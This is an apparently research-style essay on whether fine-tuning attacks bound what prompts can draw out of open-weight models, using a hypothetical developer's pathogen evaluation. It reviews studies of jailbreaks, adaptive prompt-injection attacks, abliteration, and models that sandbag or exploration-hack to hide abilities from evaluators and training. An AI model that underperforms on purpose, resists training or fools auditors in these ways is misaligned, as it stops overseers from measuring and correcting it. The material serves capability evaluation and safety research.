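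In the earlier Llama experiment, the best input-space attack on ELM reached 38 percent and the best tampering attack reached 71 percent. The new prompt reached 57 percent, far above the input-space figure but still below the tampering figure. However, the 57 percent appears to come from a version of Zephyr-7B rather than Llama. Jang and colleagues ran no fine-tuning attacks, so they couldn't compare the two methods on the same model.

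### Other kinds of model and larger ones

If fine-tuning is unusually effective on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or prompting unusually weak, every comparison in both experiments shares that bias, and testing more versions of the model would not reveal it. The Zephyr results are some reassurance, but they cover only three more protected models, and Zephyr is about the same size as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The record may not extend to models that never learned the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data from which such texts had been removed. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, far more than in the Llama experiment. Yet they did well on separate questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Because the two results come from different tests, they don't directly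 show an exception, but they suggest where to look for one. No defence in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, which is another reason to test the fine-tuned copy with textbook pages in its prompt.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full held-out comparison on a much larger model. *TamperBench* comes closest for fine-tuning. In preliminary runs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. The larger models were evidently no harder to tamper with. But larger models may also follow complicated prompts better, and the study included no prompt attacks, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning's lead over prompting grows or shrinks with model size.

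Developers have published little of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. A developer that already runs such attacks could add held-out prompts with modest extra effort. Pooling results across developers would also provide the variety of base models that the Llama experiment lacks.

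## Testing the claim on models whose hidden ability is known

Comparing attacks can show which one scores higher, but not how much they both miss. To measure that, researchers train models to hide an ability that the researchers can switch back on.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design that most later work uses. They train a model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it doesn't. The result is a password-locked model, which performs like the weaker model until someone supplies the password. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated a model with 1 billion. The researchers then try to bring out the hidden ability without the password. A convenient measure of success is

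recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

A model that scores 20 when locked, 80 with the password and 65 after fine-tuning has a recovery of 75 percent.

The password is itself a prompt, so it can stand in for a prompt that nobody has written yet. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, which excludes prompts that supply the ability themselves, as a French dictionary would in a translation test. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. If fine-tuning recovers only 75 percent of the ability, the password brings out more than fine-tuning does, and the model is an exception to the dominance claim. Because the password works by design, this test avoids a problem with held-out attacks, which may fail because they are poor attacks.

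Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning should work on a sandbagging model, based on three premises: (1) a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, (2) training penalises that underperformance, and (3) training then removes it on both sets of tasks. Experiments on locked models provide evidence about each premise.

### Hiding that training never touches

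If evaluators draw training and test tasks at random from one large pool, a model that hides an ability in one set will almost certainly hide it in the other. This is less likely with a small pool. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split into two sets of five. If a model hides only its ability to collude with other models, there is a 50 percent chance that the collusion task lands in the test set, so the model is never trained on it.

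Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether unlocking a model on one kind of problem also unlocks it on others. They fine-tuned locked models on 512 correct answers from one subject or difficulty level and tested them on the others. In mathematics, training on one kind of problem worked as well as training on every kind. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the results varied by subject. Unlocking often spread even between subjects with different passwords, but training on a subject that the lock had never covered wasn't very effective at unlocking the others.

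Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, reported a less reassuring result from a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. Both were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

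When the blue team trained Cedar on one correct answer to a hard science question, its score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on reasoning and coding answers didn't raise its hacking score, and the blue team wrongly cleared it.

Redwood points out that a model that hides its ability in only one area looks suspicious, because it has one weak score among many strong ones. Before trying any training, the blue team put the chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises at 75 percent. But it also suspected all three honest models, so its suspicions were of little use. The developer should therefore train on questions close to its pathogen test and not count on training on harmless chemistry to reveal hidden ability on that test too.

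Training and testing may also differ in who writes the text, because someone other than the model writes the demonstrations. Redwood suggests that a model that recognises its own text could do its best when continuing a demonstration but underperform when it writes the whole answer itself. Evaluators could make it harder for the model to do this by inserting human-written passages into its answers at unpredictable points.

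### Demonstrations that are good enough

Fine-tuning on demonstrations penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are better than the model's existing answers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a model of middling ability. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model when testing Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the tests' conclusions.

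Even expert demonstrations fell short on one task, which was to explain the mistake in a piece of code. Reinforcement learning had made the strong model better at this task than a model that imitated the experts. Training on the strong model's own answers recovered nearly all of its performance on every task, but an evaluator facing a real sandbagger has no such answers. As models overtake human experts, good demonstrations will become harder to write. Redwood notes that people can partly compensate with effort, for instance by spending a week on an answer that a model produces in five minutes.

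Training can also penalise the wrong behaviour. In the auditing game, the blue team trained the models to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and scores on most tasks dropped. Cedar and Oak hid their abilities by performing like a weaker model, not by refusing, so this training did not penalise their sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that other researchers have had success with anti-refusal training, often using examples much closer to the test.

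This is a serious problem for our developer, whose score of 31 came from training a copy to stop refusing. If the model also sandbags as Cedar did, most of its knowledge could still be hidden. The developer could also train the copy on correct answers to pathogen questions that aren't in the test, and use its control model to check how much a model learns from those answers.

### How little training it takes

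When the demonstrations are good and match the test, very few may be enough. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability by training repeatedly on a single demonstration. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single answer letter carries little information and is easy to memorise.

In the auditing game, training on one correct demonstration of the evaluated task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, so the researchers obtained the result for Oak after the game, when they knew where to look for sandbagging. For each model, they also used the training checkpoint with the highest test score, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

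Some honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the small model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 on reasoning tasks. Several became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the moves in the demonstration. These gains made sandbaggers hard to identify, and even with training the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. The gains matter less for an upper bound, because the bound mustn't be too low but the evaluator doesn't need to know whether a score rose because the model had been sandbagging.

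Redwood argues that a model should be able to learn not to sandbag from a few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse". This argument might not hold if the model sandbags so rarely that doing so barely affects its training score. It might also fail for abilities that training can't easily reproduce, such as learning from a month of experience on a job. A very capable model might interfere with the training, though nobody knows whether that would work.

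### When the model has to find the answers itself

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time collecting 640 answers and training the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely found a correct answer. When a locked model produced random text, there were no high-scoring answers to reinforce.

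If a locked model is right one time in ten, a round of 640 answers will contain about 64 correct ones. If it is right one time in 10,000, the chance of even one correct answer in the round is

1 − 0.9999^640 ≈ 0.06.

A model could take advantage of this by avoiding good answers during training, a strategy known as exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. Some of the models' scores stayed flat under reinforcement learning that improved ordinary models. One model got worse at biosecurity questions even though the training rewarded correct answers. The experiments used one series of models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and one reinforcement learning method, so a stronger method might have raised their scores. Still, the result is a warning for developers, because OpenAI's worst-case study of open-weight models also relied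 on reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning on good answers overcame the resistance. One of the coding models passed about 20 percent of tests when it was hiding its ability and 65 percent when it wasn't. Jang and colleagues trained it on the best answers from a smaller model, and about 100 steps of training closed the gap. This result is encouraging for evaluators who lack expert demonstrations, provided they can tell which of the smaller model's answers are good.

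Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When told little more than that they were in training, most models answered honestly or held back on safety grounds. In another experiment, 12 models could read about their training in files. An AI judge classed 18 percent of the responses as exploration hacking even when the files contained the least information. They conclude that leading models don't do this spontaneously, which seems slightly too strong given that figure. Developers have also released more capable models since.

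### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on models whose lock was strengthened with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. According to Mahran's summary, prompting brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions with both locks, but only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model in a coding task. Activation steering, which usually means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, failed.

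Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a different result by steering in another way. They compare a model's activations when it is honest and when it is hiding an ability, and find the direction *v*, a vector of length 1, that separates the two. They then replace the activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*,

which sets its position along *v* to the honest value *t* and leaves everything else alone. In one model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed near the locked level for much of the way and then rose steeply at around +31. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26 percent of the hidden ability. Setting it to the honest value at a few chosen layers recovered between 94 and 101 percent on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning.

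A threshold like this could mislead an evaluator who checks whether more effort raises the score. Doubling a weak elicitation effort might not change the score, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model had no more hidden ability.

The method needs examples of the same model being honest. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got these by using the password, but an evaluator who had the password would not need the method. The method failed on a circuit-broken model, whose later layers undid the edit.

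Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly in a later comparison. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested it against two simple prompts on models from the Elicitation Game. One prompt showed the model five questions with correct answers, and the other started the model's reply for it. The table gives the percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, for the better prompt and the better of two kinds of fine-tuning.

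| Model | Better prompt | Better fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked Mistral, base version | 58 | 39 |
| Password-locked Mistral, instruction-trained | 51 | 21 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, base version | 61 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, instruction-trained | 28 | 34 |

Prompting did better on three of the four models. Averages understate what an evaluator would get by keeping the best run, which might explain the three-point gap but can't explain the 30-point gap on the instruction-trained, password-locked model. If the reported spread of 11 points is a standard deviation, none of that model's five runs can have scored above about 41 percent.

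The training may have been too light. The paper's main experiment, on models instructed to underperform, used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. Even so, an evaluator who relied on this fine-tuning as an upper bound would have been wrong.

Prompting was much less effective on Cedar. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen sets of instructions, but Cedar improved less than some of the honest models did. Its lock was clearly better than one that five examples can open. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that recovery depends on the quality of the lock as well as the elicitation method, so evaluators should check that simple prompts fail before they use a locked model to test fine-tuning.

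### Why behaviour alone gives no upper bound

In these experiments, elicitation either changed the model or found a prompt on which its imitation of a weaker model broke down. Mahran's proof that behaviour can't reveal an exact imitation explains why an evaluator needs one or the other. It concerns which inputs an evaluator and a model can each tell apart. Let *P*(*s*) be what the evaluator perceives of an input *s*, and *Q*(*s*) what the model perceives. If the model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, there is some function *h* for which

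*P*(*s*) = *h*(*Q*(*s*)).

If a weaker model perceives only what the evaluator does and answers *E*(*P*(*s*)), the stronger model can give exactly the same answers by ignoring the extra detail it perceives and computing *E*(*h*(*Q*(*s*))).

Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each is valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. An evaluator who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten kinds. A model that notices flawed reasoning can behave exactly like one that doesn't without this evaluator detecting the difference. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 can't hide its weakness, because it has to treat the two answers alike and will get one of them wrong if the evaluator tests both.

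A pass therefore shows that a model can make certain distinctions, but a failure doesn't show that it can't unless the model was trying. Adding a second evaluator who reads the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model that pretends not to notice the flaws still looks like one that can't see them. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

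The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but it doesn't show that a real model could produce one. The model would need to know how the weaker model behaves and be able to compute the weaker model's answers. Cedar came close enough to fool the blue team. Before the blue team could train the models, it put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25 percent and recommended deploying only Cedar. It put the chance above 90 percent for each of the three honest models, one of which was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The red team had encouraged some of these mistakes by giving two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

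Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the theorem doesn't rule out exposing a hidden ability this way. The argument that fine-tuning will expose one still depends on Redwood's premises and the experiments on locked models.

### Artificial locks and natural sandbagging

All the locked models underperform because researchers trained them to. A model that began sandbagging without such training might be harder to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locks follow a simple rule, while a model that hid its ability naturally could do so in ways that depend on the situation in a much more complicated manner. They had also trained their models to do well at most of the tasks before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to elicit.

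One experiment tested whether adding the lock late made it easy to undo, using small models trained on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Fine-tuning still unlocked models that had the lock from the start of training, but it needed two to four times as many demonstrations as it did for models locked afterwards. Adding the lock late therefore makes fine-tuning look more effective than it should, though not by much in this experiment. The models had only 18 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

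Redwood replies that if fine-tuning works because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, it shouldn't matter much how the sandbagging arose. Success on a few different kinds of sandbagger would then be fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning works on others. There is some support for this, since fine-tuning on good demonstrations has worked on models that imitate a weaker model and on models that resist reinforcement learning. But Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produce sandbagging along a different direction in the activations. An edit fitted to one kind of sandbagging didn't work on another, so success on one kind may not carry over to others.

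Taylor and colleagues note that a model with its own reasons to sandbag might perform well whenever it suspects it is in training, leaving nothing to penalise, and still sandbag elsewhere. But if it has to reason about when to underperform, people who read its reasoning might catch it. Testing either possibility would require a model that sandbags for its own reasons and whose full ability is known, and nobody has one.

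For now, failure on an artificial lock is more informative than success. If a procedure can't open a lock that researchers built quickly, evaluators have no reason to trust it against a natural one. The developer can run this test by training a copy of its own model to imitate a much smaller one on harmless biology questions unless the prompt contains a password. Suppose the copy gets 20 of 100 questions right without the password and 80 with it. If training it to stop refusing raises the locked score only to 23, the training has recovered 3 of the 60 hidden points, or 5 percent. The developer's score of 31 on the pathogen test then gives almost no assurance that the model isn't hiding ability in this way.

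The password score may itself be too low. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. Either the password left some of the ability hidden, or the demonstration taught Oak something new. Redwood adds that, in general, these tests can check recovery only up to a level somebody has already observed. If no known method can bring out an ability, nobody can build a locked model that shows whether a new method reaches it.

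## Diagnosing the cases where the weaker method wins

The developer's fine-tuned copy got useful answers to 38 of the 100 pathogen questions, with 20 tries at each. The developer wrote down the claim that no team sending only text should do better. Suppose an outside team now reports 47. The right repair depends on the cause of this exception, which the developer doesn't know. For instance, more training would help if the fine-tuning run was too weak, but would make things worse if the run had damaged the model.

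### Checking that the exception is real

The team reported its best prompt's score, and the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose testers try 200 prompts once on each question, and every prompt has a 28 percent chance of getting a useful answer each time. The scores will average about 28 percent, but the best will probably be about 40. If the testers run that prompt again, they should expect 28 percent. The developer and the team should therefore both repeat their runs and compare only the new scores.

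Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, allowed for this kind of luck when they ranked attacks on commercial models. One family of attacks had the highest score on nearly every model, so they calculated confidence intervals for its rank. They were 95 percent confident that it was the most effective on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only that it was among the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

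Someone should also read the winning answers, because an attack can raise its score by changing the question. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tried an automated attack that rewrites requests. The attack turned a question about which symptoms to fake to get a prescription drug into a vague one about a fictional character. The answer was little use for the original purpose, but the automated judge gave it a high score.

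### Measurements that separate the causes

If the exception remains after these checks, four more measurements can narrow down its cause. The developer asks the original model the plain questions, fine-tunes new copies with different random seeds, tries the team's prompt on the first fine-tuned copy, and tests that copy on harmless biology. Here are invented results for five possible causes. In every row, the team's prompt scores 47 on the original model, the first copy scores 38 on plain questions, and the original model scores 80 on harmless biology.

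| Cause | Original, plain questions | Best of ten new copies, plain questions | First copy, team's prompt | First copy, harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run too weak | 6 | 55 | 56 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning damaged the model | 6 | 39 | 36 | 58 |
| Nothing suppressed | 39 | 40 | 47 | 79 |
| Prompt adds something | 6 | 39 | 59 | 79 |
| Defence reacts to tampering | 6 | 39 | 38 | 79 |

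Real results will often be less tidy, since an exception can have several causes at once.

### A search that stopped too soon

If new seeds or settings bring the copy's score up to the prompt's, the likely cause is a weak run. A weak run can also lower the score of an automated search for prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, gave them large budgets, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the adapted search.

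They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, while participants collectively succeeded in all 29. The search failed in about nine scenarios even though it had the same options as the participants, since both could change only the text.

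The comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two succeeded less often than the search. Much of the participants' lead may therefore have come from the number of independent attempts. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that parallel runs would help more than longer ones, much as repeated fine-tuning runs did against the TAR defence.

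This comparison suggests that testing a bound only against automated prompts doesn't cover the prompts that people will write. It doesn't show that prompts beat fine-tuning, because none of the methods compared changed the model's weights.

### A copy that lost ability

If fine-tuning damaged the model, the copy will do worse on harmless biology, and the team's prompt will probably work less well on it than on the original. A compliance score can hide the damage. In *Illusory Safety*, one fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek reasoning model scored over 93 percent for harmfulness and refused only 1.7 percent of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse.

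The developer can test this explanation by training more gently. If the harmless biology score recovers and the pathogen score rises to match the score from prompting, damage was the cause. The developer needs to check its own model, because the same procedure can affect models differently. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues found that their fine-tuning attacks lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on general knowledge but had little effect on three other OpenAI models.

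### Nothing for fine-tuning to recover

Fine-tuning adds little if the original model already answers plain questions about as well as the fine-tuned copy, as with the untouched and uncensored Llama models that Che and colleagues tested. A prompt may still help such a model, for example by getting it to work more carefully.

The same thing can happen on individual questions. The developer can separate the questions the original model already answers correctly from those it refuses or gets wrong. If the prompt's lead comes from questions the model never refused, removing refusals couldn't have closed the gap.

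### Extra turns, tools and people

A prompt may outperform the fine-tuned copy because it came with help the copy lacked, such as a longer conversation, a search tool or a skilled person choosing each message. The developer can test this by giving the copy the same help. If the copy's score rises well above 47, as in the fourth row of the table, the original comparison was unequal.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks that used a single message. They counted a request as an automated success if any of the six attacks worked. The human testers' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher on three defences, and 26 points higher on a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Taking the best of six attacks couldn't make up for limiting all of them to a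 single message.

Over 90 percent of the human successes on the main set of harmful requests took more than one turn. But Li and colleagues didn't restrict any of the testers to a single message, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from the extra turns rather than the people. In *MultiBreak* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks with the same harmful goals, but the single-turn prompts came from a separate method, so the number of turns wasn't the only difference. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attack may also do better because of better prompts, better rules about when to retry, or a larger search budget.

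To find out which of these matters, the developer should change one thing at a time. It can put the whole conversation into one message, or give single-message attacks the same total number of messages. It can also have someone else send the team's messages from a script. If the script works as well as the original conversation, the developer can test those messages on its copy without the team's skill.

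Prompts can also be part of fine-tuning. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues studied jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to the harmful training examples and uses the same jailbreak at test time. They trained GPT-4o on 100 harmful examples mixed with 4,900 harmless ones. Without a jailbreak, the model scored about 0.35 on StrongREJECT. Adding an innocent-looking style instruction raised the score to 0.7 or more, and jailbreaks that appealed to the model's helpfulness raised it to at least 0.8. Training without a jailbreak and then adding one at test time produced only part of the increase.

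A score of 0.35 would have been a poor upper bound on what GPT-4o could do. But the plain run was weaker than it needed to be, because the researchers had to get their data past OpenAI's moderation. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no such moderation, training only on harmful examples raised scores by around 50 percentage points. A developer with direct access to a model's weights can also train only on harmful examples.

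Jailbreaks that worked well as prompts also tended to work well in jailbreak-tuning, although there were few data points. The team's prompt is therefore a good candidate to use in the copy's training examples.

### A defence that reacts to tampering

The most worrying cause is a defence that makes a model less useful when someone tampers with it but not when someone prompts it. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) built such a defence against abliteration, an attack that finds a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. Russinovich simulated this edit during training and taught the edited model to answer hazardous questions fluently but get a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or temperature. Further training kept the unedited model refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones as before.

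The defence met its targets on seven of eight models. On Qwen3-14B, an AI judge found a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail, in 90 percent of answers after abliteration. When Russinovich instead used jailbreak prompts on the unedited model, the model refused 1.7 percent of the time, and 19 percent of its answers had a fatal flaw. Prompting therefore produced an answer without a fatal flaw about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for abliteration. An evaluator who used the abliteration result as an upper bound on prompting would have underestimated prompting's success rate by about 70 percentage points.

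The true gap may be smaller. A human expert confirmed 86 percent of the fatal flaws the judge found but was stricter about the answers the judge had passed. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts cut the estimated effect of the defence roughly in half.

A compliance score would hardly reveal the problem. On StrongREJECT requests about illegal goods and services, the edited model scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Some measures of answer quality miss it too. Russinovich put errors into 24 high-scoring answers from another test, and none of the answers lost marks under that test's scoring guide.

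Stronger tampering didn't solve the problem either. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance left fatal flaws in more than half of the defended model's answers, compared with about 8 percent for an undefended model after the same training. Fine-tuning the edited model on harmless examples reduced fatal flaws from 83 to 42 percent, but mainly by making the answers vaguer. The model still got only 16 percent of the critical details right, compared with 52 percent for an edited model that never had the defence. Training on 100 hazardous answers from another model raised this to 38 percent. An undefended model reached the same figure after the same training, so the details probably came from the new data.

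The developer can test for this cause by tampering with a version of its model saved before it added the defence. If that version gives much better answers than the defended model does after tampering, the defence either removed the knowledge or reacts to tampering. Prompting the defended model shows which of these happened, because a prompt can't bring out knowledge that is gone.

An exception like this doesn't require a deceptive defence. In a control experiment, Russinovich used ordinary training to make Qwen3-14B produce a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. The marker appeared in 78 percent of responses before abliteration and 0.14 percent afterwards, although nobody had designed it to disappear. Abliteration could also suppress a dangerous behaviour that a developer is trying to measure.

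Defences against fine-tuning can leave a related gap. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such defences assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. Pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge, which an attacker may be able to elicit without any fine-tuning.

### Choosing a response

Strengthening the run makes sense when new seeds, better settings or gentler training close the gap. The developer should turn the fix into a general rule, such as training ten copies of every model, and then test that rule against new prompts, because the prompt that exposed the problem is no longer a held-out attack. The exception still counts against the old procedure.

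If different methods fall short on different models, the developer can run several and take the highest score, and the methods should work in different ways. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten harmful requests with answers or ten examples that gave the model a new identity. Both raised its average harmfulness from about 1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. The harmful examples weakened the signal in the model's upper layers that a request was harmful. The identity examples left that signal intact, but the model still complied.

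Two attacks with the same score can therefore work differently, and a defence that blocks one may not block the other. Leong and colleagues studied only one small model and didn't compare fine-tuning with prompts, so their result supports running both attacks but doesn't show that together they cover every prompt. Che and colleagues cite this result when they warn that tampering and input-space attacks may be too different for one to substitute for the other.

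Narrowing the claim is reasonable if the developer knows why the weaker method won, can check in advance which models are affected, and can stop attackers from using the excluded method. A claim could exclude models with nothing suppressed, because the developer can identify them from the original model's score on plain questions. It could exclude images if the product doesn't accept them.

A larger safety margin suits small exceptions that the developer understands but can't eliminate. If prompts have beaten fine-tuning by two to six points on a varied set of models, adding ten points to the margin might be sensible. No practical margin would cover a 70-point error like the one on Qwen3-14B.

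The developer should withdraw the claim if an exception is large and unexplained, or if the defence reacts to tampering. The developer could then propose a new claim, that fine-tuning a copy of the model from before the defence was added gives an upper bound on what prompts can elicit from the defended model. Using the earlier copy would avoid the defence's reaction, but the new claim would need its own tests.

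### From discovery to a revised claim

Suppose the outside team got its 47 useful answers through conversations of up to ten messages. The developer repeats the conversations, and two biologists who don't know where the answers came from judge 45 useful. The developer also fine-tunes ten new copies of the model with new seeds, and these score between 35 and 40. On 12 questions, the conversations worked both times and all ten copies failed. This is very unlikely to be luck, and the copies trained with new seeds still score lower than the conversations.

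The original model answers only six plain questions usefully, so it does have something to recover. The best copy scores 76 on harmless biology, compared with the original's 80, a loss of 5 percent. If it lost the same share of its pathogen knowledge, an undamaged copy would score about

40 / 0.95 ≈ 42,

which is still below 45.

Next, the developer tries the team's conversations on the best copy and gets 57 useful answers. Fine-tuning evidently hasn't made the model respond badly to the conversations, and they add something the copy lacked. When the developer puts each conversation into a single message for the original model, the score falls to 21, so the model seems to need to give its own replies during the conversation.

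The developer could limit its claim to single messages, but its users can hold conversations. It changes the bounding method instead:

> The claim covers version 1.0 of the model and our 100 pathogen questions. We fine-tune ten copies with different random seeds and ask each copy every question, both in a single message and in conversations of up to ten messages, with 20 tries in each format. No team of up to ten people working for three months, with the same limits on tries and messages, will get useful answers to more questions than our copies do together.

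The copies together get useful answers to 61 questions. Two new teams, which haven't seen the first team's conversations, get 44 and 48 from the original model. The revised claim held in its first test, but its bound of 61 is above the developer's limit of 50. The old claim had appeared to leave a margin of 12 points. Nobody has found a prompt that reaches 50, but the developer can no longer use the bound to argue that none exists. It would have to suppress more of the knowledge and measure again, or find another argument for release.

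### Whether rare exceptions matter

A developer might reply that exceptions are too rare to worry about, since known prompts beat fine-tuning on only one of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested. This is a fair point about accidents but not about attackers, who look for the prompt that works. Suppose each new kind of prompt has a 1.5 percent chance of beating the developer's copy. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 kinds succeeds is

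1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 0.78.

Many prompts resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. But once one person publishes a successful prompt, nobody else has to search for one.

The reply is stronger if exceptions are rare among models rather than among prompts, because an attacker who needs this developer's model can't turn it into an exception. However, an attacker who can use any company's model will pick the one where prompting works best. Exceptions may also be rare among questions. An attacker who needs help with one particular step can't replace it with an easier question, but that step may itself be an exception.

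Attackers also need to recognise a good answer. About one in ten answers from the edited, defended Qwen3-14B had no fatal flaw. Russinovich tested ways of choosing among four answers without knowing which were right, and none picked one without a fatal flaw for more than 18 percent of the prompts. Collecting 64 answers and taking the most common value for each critical detail gave a fully usable procedure for 8 percent of the prompts. On the defended Qwen3.5-27B, where about half of the answers had no fatal flaw, the same method worked for 63 percent.

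The rarity of good answers therefore gives some protection when they are also hard to check. This may apply to a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try, but it applies much less to hacking code, which an attacker can often test immediately by running it.

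## Extending the bound to attacks, tasks and attackers not yet seen

Suppose the developer suppresses more of the pathogen knowledge and repeats the whole evaluation on version 1.1 of its model. Together, the ten fine-tuned copies now give useful answers to 25 of the 100 questions, well below the limit of 50. Two new outside teams get 14 and 18 useful answers from the model itself. The developer then starts selling version 1.1, and strangers start writing prompts for it.

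To rely on the 25, the developer has to reason inductively from attacks it has seen to attacks it hasn't. The argument is that fine-tuning covered the held-out attacks and future attacks will resemble them, so fine-tuning will probably cover future attacks too. The held-out tests support only the first premise. How plausible the second is depends on whether the attack, the task or the attacker is new.

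### New attacks on the same model

The developer's claim covers every prompt that ten people could write in three months, including prompts that nobody has written. The held-out prompts are good evidence for the claim only if they were a fair sample of that whole set.

One reason to think so is the theory that most jailbreaks work by getting round refusals. If that is right, fine-tuning elicits more because it removes the refusals, and jailbreaks have little to add after that. Redwood Research argues that a developer with a well-motivated theory needs less experimental evidence than one without. This theory is also easy to check as new attacks appear, because the developer can try each one on a fine-tuned copy, as it did with the first team's conversations. If an attack also raises the copy's score, the theory doesn't explain that attack, and the developer should expect more like it.

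The developer can also test the second premise directly by freezing its fine-tuning procedure in January and running every new attack that researchers publish by December. If there are 12 attacks and none beats the fine-tuned copies, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that more than about 22 percent of such attacks would, assuming the attacks are independent. But attackers may keep their best prompts private, so published attacks could be a poor sample.

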